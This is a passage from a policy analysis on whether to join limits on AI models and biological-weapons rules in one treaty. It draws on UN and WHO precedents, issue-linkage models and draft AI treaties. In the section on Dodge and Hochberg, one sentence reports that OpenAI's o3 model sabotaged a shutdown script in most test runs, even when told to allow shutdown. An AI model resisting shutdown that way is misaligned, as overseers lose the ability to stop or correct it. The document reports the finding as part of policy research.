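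The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the other three subjects. The Council would lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports only after deciding that Iraq had met every demand, so Iraq could not end the ban by cooperating on missiles while lying about biological weapons.

For four years Iraq falsely denied having made any biological weapons. UNSCOM's inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. In August a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

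Those warheads show the practical case for joint inspection. Inspectors counting missiles and inspectors tracing anthrax had to account for the same objects, and they worked for the same commission. The work of AI and biological inspectors would overlap much less, except in testing a model's skill in biology.

UNSCOM also shows how an inspection body can lose trust. Its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military, and the Council replaced the commission that year. Inspectors returned under a new body in November 2002 and left again before the American-led invasion of March 2003. A long search after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons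 in 1991. The inspections had achieved more than the invading governments believed.

A country accepts terms like these only after losing a war. China and the United States would not accept them, and as permanent members of the UN Security Council, either could veto a resolution to impose them.

Resolution 1540 bound many more states but required much less of them. The UN Security Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them, but only where terrorists, smugglers or other private actors might obtain them. Each government must pass its own laws, guard its materials and control its exports. A Council committee collects reports and arranges help, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a state for weak laws.

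UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in one short text because states had much the same duty for each, which was to keep them from non-state actors. The nuclear powers on the Council also kept all their own weapons. More than 180 states have since submitted at least one report, though a report may describe laws that a government barely enforces. Some states objected that the Council's fifteen members had legislated for everyone without the long negotiation that a treaty requires.

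Resolution 1540 is the most encouraging of the eight precedents for governing AI-assisted biological weapons. It succeeded in joining several subjects because it targeted private groups and gave states very few obligations that other states could check. American, Chinese and Russian interests are also closest today on private groups.

### A finished treaty that nobody can sign

A dispute over one part of the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is holding up the rest. Member states adopted the agreement in May 2025, but they still disagree about Article 12, which covers pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under that system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies made from them.

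Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement could not settle the details, so they put only the principles into the agreement and left the rest to an annex. Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted* describes this as a deliberate choice. Postponing a hard subject is a common tactic, and the BWC's drafters did the same with chemical weapons. But the BWC took effect while the chemical talks went on. By contrast, states may sign the Pandemic Agreement only after the World Health Assembly has also adopted the annex, according to the resolution that adopted the agreement (World Health Assembly, 2025). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

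The working group on the annex began work in July 2025 and was due to finish by May 2026. On 1 May its members agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). By the time a further two weeks of talks ended on 13 November, the agreed text had been on hold for a year and a half. The members reported significant progress and kept May 2027 as their new target, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. They have scheduled three more rounds for January, February and March.

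African countries have the most at stake in keeping access linked to benefit sharing. Speaking for them in November, Algeria called the two "inseparable pillars on an equal footing" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The African group wants countries or regions to keep pathogen samples and data. A manufacturer would get access only after signing an agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

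Their insistence is understandable, because if they let the rest of the agreement take effect, they would have to trust a promise to negotiate benefits later. Article IX of the BWC shows how long such a promise can take to fulfil. Their leverage may also be shrinking. Pakistan acknowledged the view that manufacturers can obtain a pathogen's genetic sequence anyway, but replied that countries will share quickly only when they "can see what comes back".

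This is the only one of the eight cases in which private companies hold most of what one side wants. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round talked about contracts, and that developing countries wanted binding ones with drug companies. The United States, home to several of the largest of these companies, has left WHO. But the negotiators are asking companies to share products, not to stop developing them, so the case offers little evidence on whether governments could restrain an industry as they would have to for AI.

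### Where the links held

| Case | Subjects joined | Form | Parties | Did the link hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925, and the later talks | Chemical and biological weapons | Common text, then separate treaties | Most states, with the superpowers decisive by 1971 | Yes for a ban on use; no for a ban on possession | BWC in 1972 without inspectors; chemical treaty in 1993 with them |
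| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missiles and missile defences | Package of two agreements | United States and Soviet Union | Until both took effect | Missile freeze expired in 1977; limits on defences lasted until 2002 |
| Nuclear and space talks, from 1985 | Long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons | Linked negotiations | United States and Soviet Union | No | Deadlock in 1986; missile treaties in 1987 and 1991; none on space |
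| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Borders, military exercises, trade and human rights | Political declaration | 35 states | Yes in the text; unevenly in practice | Borders accepted; human-rights promises often broken but regularly reviewed |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 1980 | Several kinds of weapon | Framework with protocols | 128 states | Loose by design | Five protocols; two stricter bans made elsewhere; autonomous weapons undecided |
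| Resolution 687, 1991 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles | Order of the Security Council | Imposed on Iraq | Yes, while inspectors had access | Most weapons destroyed, but major powers remained unconvinced |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Private access to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Order of the Security Council | All UN members | Yes | New national laws, with uneven enforcement and no inspectors |
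| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Pandemic preparedness, pathogen sharing and access to medicines | Common text with a required annex | WHO members | Yes, so far | Adopted, but not open for signature |

Moscow agreed to separate biological from chemical weapons in 1971, and intermediate-range missiles from missile defense in 1987. In both cases, an agreement on one subject was nearly ready while a great power refused to limit the other, and a treaty was agreed within about nine months of the separation. The SALT I and Helsinki packages held together until they were signed because each side badly wanted a part that the other disliked. A deal on AI and biological weapons would need a similar trade between Washington and Beijing, but the concession Beijing wants most is access to American chips, which neither a ban on biological weapons nor a limit on AI models would provide.

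## The arguments for and against joining the two

The case for joining the two subjects starts from a simple economic model in which a government signs an agreement only if it expects to gain from it. Two proposals that would each hurt a different government may still benefit both governments when combined. Negotiators can therefore sometimes settle two subjects together when they could have settled neither alone.

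Suppose a fishing agreement is worth +3 to country A and −1 to country B, and a railway agreement is worth −1 to A and +3 to B. Each agreement fails on its own because one country would lose by it. Together they are worth +2 to each country, so both sign. A could instead have paid B to accept the fishing agreement, but governments rarely pay cash for treaties, so they trade concessions on other subjects.

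Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the theory of exchange to argue that linking issues can benefit both sides. But they noted that most well-known linkages of their time were attempts by countries to use their power over one issue to win on another. President Nixon, for instance, tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, count Tollison and Willett among the pioneers of the idea, along with the negotiation scholar James Sebenius, who wrote in 1983. They add that the pioneers warned that linkage makes negotiating more costly.

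### Would AI and biology make a trade?

The fishing and railway deal works because each country loses on a different subject. That is probably not true of AI and biological weapons. The United States and China would both gain from rules that keep private groups from making biological weapons, so neither should need a reward for accepting them. Neither wants limits on training AI models, and the United States would lose more from such limits because it leads in AI. The values in this table are invented, but they roughly reflect these gains and losses.

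| Proposal | United States | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against private biological weapons | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Limits on training AI models | −4 | −1 | Both refuse |
| The two together | −2 | +1 | The United States refuses |

With these values, joining the subjects destroys an agreement that both countries would have signed.

If an accident convinced Washington that it needed AI limits, while Beijing still mildly disliked them, Beijing might accept them to get the biological rules. But Washington's threat to withhold the biological rules would not be very believable, because Washington wants them too. Beijing could refuse the AI limits and expect Washington to offer the biological rules separately later.

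More promising trades are possible within each subject, and they don't require joining the two. In AI, the United States might like Chinese companies to stop publishing models that give serious help with biology, and China wants better chips. In biological weapons, developing countries might accept stricter laboratory rules in return for equipment and training.

Some who favour talking to China oppose even a trade confined to AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. If he is right, the one concession that might persuade China to accept limits on AI is not available.

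Negotiating over two subjects at once can also help rivals understand each other. When governments negotiate over only one, each has a reason to claim that it is vital, so the other side learns little from the claim. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, uses a mathematical model to show that with two subjects, states can sometimes reveal through statements alone which one matters more to them. If Chinese negotiators had to choose between laboratory inspections for everyone and better access to chips, their choice would show which they valued more. This is a good reason to discuss both subjects in the same talks, but the talks need not end in a single treaty.

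Linking two issues can produce an agreement when separate negotiations on each would fail, but linking AI limits to biological rules would not do so, at least while both powers oppose the AI limits.

### Evidence from military alliances

The model shows only that linkage can work. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) tested linkage in practice, using European negotiations over military alliances from 1860 to 1945. He included failed talks, which collections of treaties leave out. He compared negotiations in which a government had offered trade concessions with similar ones without such offers. The offers raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points.

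In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) studied whether governments keep linked promises, using the case of buffer states, which lie between two countries that are fighting or have recently fought. Their neighbours are prone to invade them, so they find it hard to keep allies committed. Poast found that trade provisions made alliances more credible even for these states.

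These findings have several weaknesses. Failed talks are poorly recorded, so the records may omit some trade offers that achieved nothing, which would make the offers look more effective than they were. Poast found that trade offers lowered the chance of agreement from 1815 to 1859. He attributes this to governments not valuing such offers then, but he had few cases from those years. Sceptics also suspect that governments add subjects mainly when they already expect to agree, or that a rival reads the offer as a sign of weakness.

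Barbara Koremenos, another political scientist, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Her sample extends well beyond alliances and is useful for studying how governments design treaties. But it contains only treaties that governments concluded, so it cannot show whether joining subjects in one treaty made agreement more likely.

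The studies of alliances have an even more basic problem as a guide to AI. The other government wanted the trade concessions, whereas both leading powers dislike limits on training AI models. Poast's results support adding something attractive to an unpopular agreement, but they provide very little evidence about adding another unpopular agreement to it.

### Making cheats lose both agreements

Linkage might also discourage cheating after states have signed. A state keeps an agreement when continued cooperation is worth more to it than what it could gain by cheating. If cheating on either agreement ends both, a state that would gain by breaking one alone can still have reason to keep it, provided the other agreement's benefits are large enough.

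Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published the standard version of this model in 1990. They asked whether companies that compete in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. Spagnolo examines linkage between governments in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (2001).

Suppose a government cares as much about this year as about all future years combined. It would gain 1 by cheating on biology and 4 by cheating on AI, and would lose 3 for each subject on which the other side stopped cooperating.

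| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology alone | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| AI alone | 4 | 3 | No |
| Joint agreement | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Joint agreement, with an AI gain of 6 | 7 | 6 | No |

Biology's surplus of 2 covers AI's shortfall of 1, so the joint agreement holds. If the gain from cheating on AI rises to 6, the shortfall grows to 3, which is more than the surplus can cover. Each government then expects the other to cheat, and the joint agreement fails, even though a separate biological agreement would have survived. A breakthrough that made large AI models much more valuable could raise the gain this much after everyone had signed.

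So far the model assumes that inspectors always catch cheats. If they instead catch nine in ten on AI but only one in four on biology, both separate agreements fail. Cheating on biology would bring an average loss of 0.75, less than the gain of 1, and cheating on AI an average loss of 2.7, less than the gain of 4. Under a joint agreement, a cheat caught on either subject loses 6. The average loss is then 1.5 for cheating on biology, 5.4 for cheating on AI, and about 5.6 for cheating on both, which gains 5. Each loss is larger than the gain, so the joint agreement holds, which supports linking the two subjects.

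The joint agreement depends on very good AI inspections. If inspectors caught only 60% of AI violations, a country that cheated on AI would lose 3.6 on average but gain 4, so the joint agreement would fail. It would fail even if inspectors had improved enough at biology to catch, say, half of the violations, which would let a separate biological agreement hold.

False alarms would also do more harm under a joint treaty. If false suspicion of a laboratory had a 10% chance of ending cooperation each year, the expected loss would be 0.3 a year under a separate biological agreement and 0.6 under a joint one. This is a serious drawback because most alarms from laboratories would probably be false.

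The weakest premise is that threatening to end all cooperation on biology would deter a country from breaking the AI rules. The United States has shown no wish to have biological weapons back since it gave them up in 1969, so China would know that training an oversized AI model would not lead the United States to make anthrax weapons.

Washington could more plausibly withdraw from inspections, joint research or technical assistance. Suppose these are worth 1 to China instead of 3. China would then gain 5 and lose only 4 by cheating on both subjects, and the joint agreement would fail. The arithmetic of pooled enforcement is correct, but the threat to abandon a ban is weak when countries want to keep it regardless of what others do.

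### Can the ban on biological weapons last without AI rules?

A different argument for joining the subjects does not depend on bargaining. It can be set out as follows:

1. AI will give more people the ability to make biological weapons, and may make the weapons more useful to states.
2. The ban has lasted partly because few people could make the weapons and few governments thought them useful.
3. The BWC does not require governments to control the AI models that could change this.
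4. The ban will therefore fail unless a treaty adds rules for AI.

The claim about ability is plausible but uncertain, because the best laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners and used models from 2025. The claim about the convention is mostly right, and NTI calls the pace of science a "defining test" for the convention.

It is less clear that the ban would fail, since a series of attacks could do terrible harm without weakening the legal ban. A terrorist group that released a pathogen would be committing a crime nearly everywhere, and other governments would be unlikely to conclude that they should have biological weapons too. The ban also survived the discovery that one of its depositaries had broken it for years.

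The greater danger to the ban comes from states. Many generals have dismissed biological weapons as slow and hard to control. If AI helped a government design an agent that was fast, predictable and harmless to its own troops, those objections would no longer apply. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and a designer would have to test such an agent on living things before trusting it. This version of the argument should still worry the BWC's parties most, because a government that expected a decisive advantage might leave the convention openly.

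Even if all of this is right, the ban would need rules only for AI used in biology. Governments could write them as national laws, an agreed interpretation or a separate protocol. A cap on all large training runs would restrict models with no biological use and miss small protein-design models. The argument therefore supports regulating the overlap between AI and biology, but not governing all of both subjects in one treaty.

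### Earlier proposals for one treaty

In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) proposed one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought that bioengineering already posed a risk of global catastrophe and that the other two would do so later.

Wilson argues that because an accident in one country could harm everyone, rules must apply everywhere. He cites Richard Seed, an American physicist who said he would clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. He adds that the technologies will increasingly overlap, for example when an AI system invents something that uses bioengineering. A single treaty could also cover new technologies without governments having to start again each time.

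He considered amending existing treaties and concluded that governments would have to change them radically. The Biological Weapons Convention permits research for peaceful purposes, however risky, because its drafters were concerned with weapons. A laboratory that makes a flu virus more contagious to study it may comply with the convention and still let the virus escape.

In Wilson's treaty, a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would have wide powers, including the power to require permits and impose bans. It could act once there were "reasonable grounds for concern", and developers would then have to show that their work was acceptably safe. Experts might, for instance, stop scientists from making certain deadly viruses until a vaccine had proved effective, or require a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons. The treaty's parties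 could add a new technology by a simple or two-thirds majority, and the decision would bind all of them.

Wilson models this voting rule on the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, but the protocol gives majorities less power. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on substances it already covers, but adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Wilson would let a majority impose controls on a whole new technology, even in countries that voted against them. The leading AI powers would be very unlikely to join a treaty with that rule.

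Wilson's premise about overlap still holds, and phages designed by AI are a good example. His choice of technologies looks weaker now, because the self-replicating nanorobots that worried many people in 2013 have not appeared. A treaty written then might have regulated them for years. He could answer that he wanted flexible rules and an expert body for this reason, but that flexibility is also what would make governments most reluctant to join.

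Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, reviewed the UN bodies that might host the negotiations and found a problem with each. The World Health Organization, for example, had concluded only one treaty and had no mandate for AI. They thought the best option might be a new organisation that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They acknowledged widespread "treaty fatigue", and thought it would take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or a catastrophe to overcome it.

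Few people have examined these questions closely. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* found only a handful of studies of whether existing international law is adequate for global catastrophic risks. Wilson's proposal is still a useful list of what one treaty might do, but he explains why the world needs such a treaty much better than he explains why any powerful government would accept it.

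### Starting with a fear that both sides share

Diplomats might begin with AI-assisted biological weapons because every major power fears them, then use the trust they build to discuss harder matters. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* (2024) made this case before China and the United States held their first official talks on AI. Neither government wants terrorists to have chemical or biological weapons, and both have experience with inspections. China has admitted inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons hundreds of times.

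The first talks, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Singer recounts that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Although the two sides shared a fear, they evidently did not agree on what to discuss.

Singer thinks the chances had improved by May 2026. Chinese institutions had begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his own company's. Singer wanted the governments to begin with how to test models, but not to exchange specialised biological knowledge, because a list of questions that reveals whether a model is dangerous could also help someone build a weapon.

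The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a longer series of steps ahead of the September summit, beginning with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The two governments would then define a "genuine security threat" from AI that would require them to slow development, and set up a working group to compare how each was testing and restricting its models. They have since agreed on a channel for incidents, similar to the red phone, but have announced no such definition.

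Talks about a shared danger can plausibly build contacts and habits that later help with other subjects, but there is still little evidence that such talks lead to limits on AI itself. And if the easy subject is meant to come first, negotiators should sign an agreement on it as soon as they can rather than wait to include it in a joint treaty.

### Lewis's case for amending existing treaties

James Lewis's CEPA article arguing against a new agreement is dated 31 August 2026, before Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue in September. Parts of it may be older, because Lewis says that researchers first designed viruses with AI "earlier this month", although the phage designs had been public since 2025.

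Lewis argues that AI is not a weapon, that nobody understands it well enough to set lasting limits, and that each additional participant makes agreement harder. Lewis concludes that governments should amend existing treaties and may never need one specifically for AI.

Treaties often regulate ordinary things that could contribute to a weapon. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear power stations because a state could divert their fuel, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers industrial chemicals that can also be ingredients of nerve gas. The fact that AI is not a weapon therefore doesn't settle much about whether a treaty should cover it. That depends on whether the treaty could regulate AI without imposing too great a burden.

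Lewis's argument about thresholds is stronger. He compares AI with missiles, which a group of exporting countries, the Missile Technology Control Regime, controls with limits on range and payload. Its best-known limit covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Such a missile will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today, but the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling. The missile regime isn't a treaty, so even his example of a durable threshold did not require one.

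His point that agreement gets harder with every participant counts more heavily against a joint treaty than against a treaty on AI alone. A handful of countries could reach a useful agreement on training large models, but adding biological weapons would bring in nearly 190 more. He also thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to begin because its membership is too broad. By the same reasoning, his own proposal to amend the BWC will be very hard to carry out, because the convention has almost as many members and in practice works by consensus.

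Lewis also claims that AI doesn't change the reasons against using biological weapons. He supports this by saying nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. That leaves out the Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The difficulty of controlling a disease may well deter an army, but it would matter much less to a small group that wanted chaos.

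The final obstacle Lewis sees is that the great powers do not want a deal. He thought one possible form, a promise by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, was unlikely. The three leaders made no such promise when they met in Shenzhen in November. The September summit suggests he was too pessimistic about AI talks in general, but he has been right so far about biological weapons.

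### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements on AI altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute that works mainly on nuclear strategy, published their paper in July. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology with no unit that inspectors could count or cap.
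2. China would cheat, while American law would make the United States comply.
3. China is behind, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone down.
4. The United States should therefore refuse such agreements and deny China advanced chips and the means to make them.

Dodge and Hochberg say that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, using ideas from a conversation with one of them. That section contains the claim about inspections and the charge that AI arms control is a "category error". Being written by a model does not make the argument wrong, but it needed more checking. According to the section, both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025 wrongly treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Yet it also describes the American plan as a commitment to win a race, which does not fit that criticism.

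Inspectors could at least count advanced chips, so the claim that they would have nothing to count is too strong. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires the United States to know where its chips go, including those already sold. They concede that current controls leak badly, and cite three men charged in Singapore with lying about where servers containing Nvidia chips would end up. If officials can learn to track chips for export controls, inspectors could use much the same methods for a treaty.

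Their fear of unequal compliance deserves more weight. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements, both of which happened. For China, they rely mainly on its trade record, which is weaker evidence of how it would act under an arms treaty with inspectors. Still, a country that obeyed a limit on AI while its rival secretly broke it could fall behind in a technology that matters to its military and economy.

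*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point using the naval treaties that followed the First World War. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. When Japan left the system in 1934, the others found they had designed their fleets around limits their adversary no longer accepted. R Street concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. The treaties' record is somewhat better than this suggests, since Japan had to give two years' notice and the United States went on to build far more ships than Japan could.

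The risk that China would cheat while the United States complied is a strong objection to limits on AI but a weak one to stricter biological rules. The United States has no biological arsenal and does not plan to build one, so it gives up no weapon by remaining bound by the existing ban. If China cheated, a treaty with inspections would offer some chance of finding out. This is a good reason to keep the two apart, because in a joint treaty, opposition to the AI limits would extend to the biological rules.

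Dodge and Hochberg's alternative may also be temporary. They cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could extend it to ten. In the meantime, they want the United States to move as fast as possible. But they also report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They say such behaviour makes controlling the spread of AI "incredibly important", but moving faster than China would not make those models easier to shut down.

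### Could new negotiations damage the old ban?

One argument against a joint treaty is that new negotiations would put the existing ban on biological weapons at risk. Nobody openly defends these weapons, and the ban is simple and nearly universal, but governments could use the talks to trade parts of it away or cast doubt on what it means.

Joining the two subjects poses a limited legal risk to the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I would remain in force even if delegates failed to agree on AI, and a state that wanted to leave the convention could already do so.

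Delegates could do more harm by adding detail. In the protocol talks of the 1990s, Russia wanted lists of biological agents and threshold quantities. Western governments worried that states would treat anything missing from a list, or below a threshold, as permitted. Similarly, if a treaty banned biological design models above a certain size, a government might claim that a smaller model was lawful even in a weapons programme. Drafters could guard against this by stating that the new rules do not narrow Article I, but every government would have to accept that sentence.

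The BWC may also be less secure than its membership suggests. A workshop report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026) says that two years earlier the BWC had "looked central" to efforts to strengthen the norm against biological weapons. A loss of standing could be a reason to leave the convention alone or to repair it soon. The political climate is also unfavorable. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in November against "quoting laws to men with swords".

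The BWC's parties are already renegotiating much of the system around Article I, including its science advice and possible verification, and the ban has survived. So not every negotiation endangers the ban. But careless wording about AI could weaken the general-purpose criterion, and a joint treaty would contain a great deal of wording about AI.

### How deadlock spreads

The last objection is that governments could not conclude a single treaty until they had settled its hardest part. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call a requirement that any agreement cover several subjects a "negotiation tie-in". Under a tie-in, governments that agreed on laboratories but not on data centres would have no treaty on either.

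The recent talks on autonomous weapons suggest how long the AI half of a joint treaty might take to negotiate. The same forum, which works by consensus, banned blinding lasers in 1995, according to WGCU. On autonomous weapons, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, but governments only extended the talks. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained to the Los Angeles Times that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year. Limits on general-purpose AI would affect far more of the economy than limits on autonomous weapons.

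Suppose, as a rough guess, that separate talks have a 50% chance of producing a biological agreement and a 10% chance of producing an AI agreement, and that the two outcomes are independent. A joint treaty that needs agreement on both would then have a 5% chance. Supporters of linkage would object that joining the subjects changes these odds, but it would have to change them enough to justify giving up separate talks.

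Whether a joint treaty is a better bet than separate talks depends on how much someone values AI limits compared with stricter biological rules. If the two are worth the same, a joint treaty would need a 30% chance of success to match separate talks. If AI limits are worth ten times as much, it would need only about 14%. Someone who thinks advanced AI could end civilisation may therefore reasonably accept a gamble that a biologist would reject. But however much someone values AI limits, joining the subjects makes sense only if it makes those limits more likely than separate talks would, and there is little evidence that it would.

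Drafters could protect the biological rules from a deadlock over AI by letting them take effect while the AI talks continued. But a government could then accept the biological rules and refuse the AI limits, which would remove most of the leverage that linking the two was supposed to provide.

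## What a combined treaty would have to contain

Anyone drafting a combined treaty would have to decide, clause by clause, how closely to link AI and biological weapons. The BWC supplies much of the biological half. For the AI half, several people outside government have published drafts.

### Drafts to borrow from

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty to cap compute is now mainly of historical interest, because it leaves the hardest parts to later talks. States would report the locations of their large concentrations of chips, but would promise only to negotiate how to admit outside evaluators and set up an agency. Miotti names the NPT and the CWC among the treaties he patterned the draft on, and his withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's. One unusual article requires each state to write and regularly test a plan for stopping a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model.

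*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. The draft would ban developing such AI and set up an agency structured much like the OPCW, with a conference of all parties, a 15-member council and a technical secretariat. Its notes cite precedents for many of the articles. For example, the preamble follows the NPT's, and the inspectors' duty of secrecy resembles one in the IAEA's statute. The drafters acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

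*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, November 2025) has very similar wording but replaces the 15-member council with one that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how an agreement should end.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Finke |
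|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Assumes a compute cap but sets no number |
| Oversight below the ban | National regulation above 10²¹ FLOP | Report to the agency in advance from 10²² FLOP | Not covered |
| Who changes the limit | A future agency, with a yearly review by the parties | The agency's head for 30 days, then a majority of the council | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
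| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice to withdraw | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |

All of these cover only AI, yet both the book's treaty and MIRI's version expect governments to divide the contents among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. A combined treaty would instead add biological weapons to the same agreement.

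### What drafters can and cannot supply

| Requirement | Can drafters meet it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A stated common purpose | Now | A broad purpose could let a breach on one subject affect the other |
| A core ban | Now for biological weapons; no known solution for general AI models | No fixed number tracks how dangerous a model is |
| A rule for AI-assisted weapons | With known work, for new models | Nobody can recall a published model |
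| AI limits that change without a new ratification | Now, as a legal device | Governments must accept limits they cannot foresee |
| Declarations and inspection | With known work for large data centres; only partly for laboratories | Inspectors cannot show that a country has no hidden weapons laboratory |
| Protection of secrets | With known work | Secure equipment for checking models is still immature |
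| A technical body | Now | Members may not pay |
| Conditions for entry into force | Now, on paper | The necessary states may not ratify |
| A response to breach | No known solution when a great power is the offender | Nobody can compel it |
| Separate exits | Now | They weaken the link between the subjects |

A careful drafter would give the AI and biological weapons halves of the treaty separate purposes. Few governments would object to a preamble that committed the parties to preventing mass deaths from deliberate disease or uncontrolled AI, but a party could cite that common purpose to argue that an oversized training run was a material breach of the whole agreement.

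Drafters could ban biological weapons by repeating Article I of the BWC and adding that nothing in the new treaty narrows it. They could also ban AI models that a state builds for a biological weapons programme. A ban on dangerous general models is much harder to define. MIRI's paper estimates that training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban on new training above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore forbid companies from training new models with as much compute as models that anyone can already download.

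### Limits that can change

Some existing treaties let their parties change a limit without a new ratification. In November 2019 the CWC's parties added Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of chemicals, and the change took effect the following June without new approval from national parliaments. Under the CWC, a technical change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If Anyone Builds It has a nearly identical clause.

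Ninety days may be too slow for AI, so the draft also lets the agency's director-general change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let a majority set limits on their companies. In MIRI's version, either country could veto the change, and the old limit would then return after 30 days even if it had become dangerously high.

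Negotiators could reverse that default by making the limit fall automatically unless the United States and China agreed to stop it. MIRI's paper uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell at that rate would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, which a single H100 chip could reach in four months. An automatic schedule would therefore keep the treaty up to date for a few years, until the limit became too low to enforce.

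In 2006 a US appeals court declined to treat certain later decisions under the Montreal Protocol as law it could enforce, so Congress would probably have to pass a statute telling a federal agency to adopt each new AI limit. Governments might try to shape the limits to suit themselves. Lewis claims in his CEPA article that in conventional arms talks China used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

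### Inspectors, secrets and money

The If Anyone Builds It draft has the most detailed rules for declaring chips. Parties would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site monitored by the agency. They would file a register within 120 days, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Drafters of the biological half could start from Ambassador Tóth's 2001 compromise text. Officials would not find everything under either set of rules, but they could begin work on both without waiting for a scientific discovery.

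The same draft is weaker on protecting secrets. It provides for supervised and logged access to training data, but also lets the agency demand copies of a model during and after training. An agency that stored copies of several countries' models would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors should instead test a model on the host's own computers and take away only the results. In laboratories, they could use the CWC's rules for managed access.

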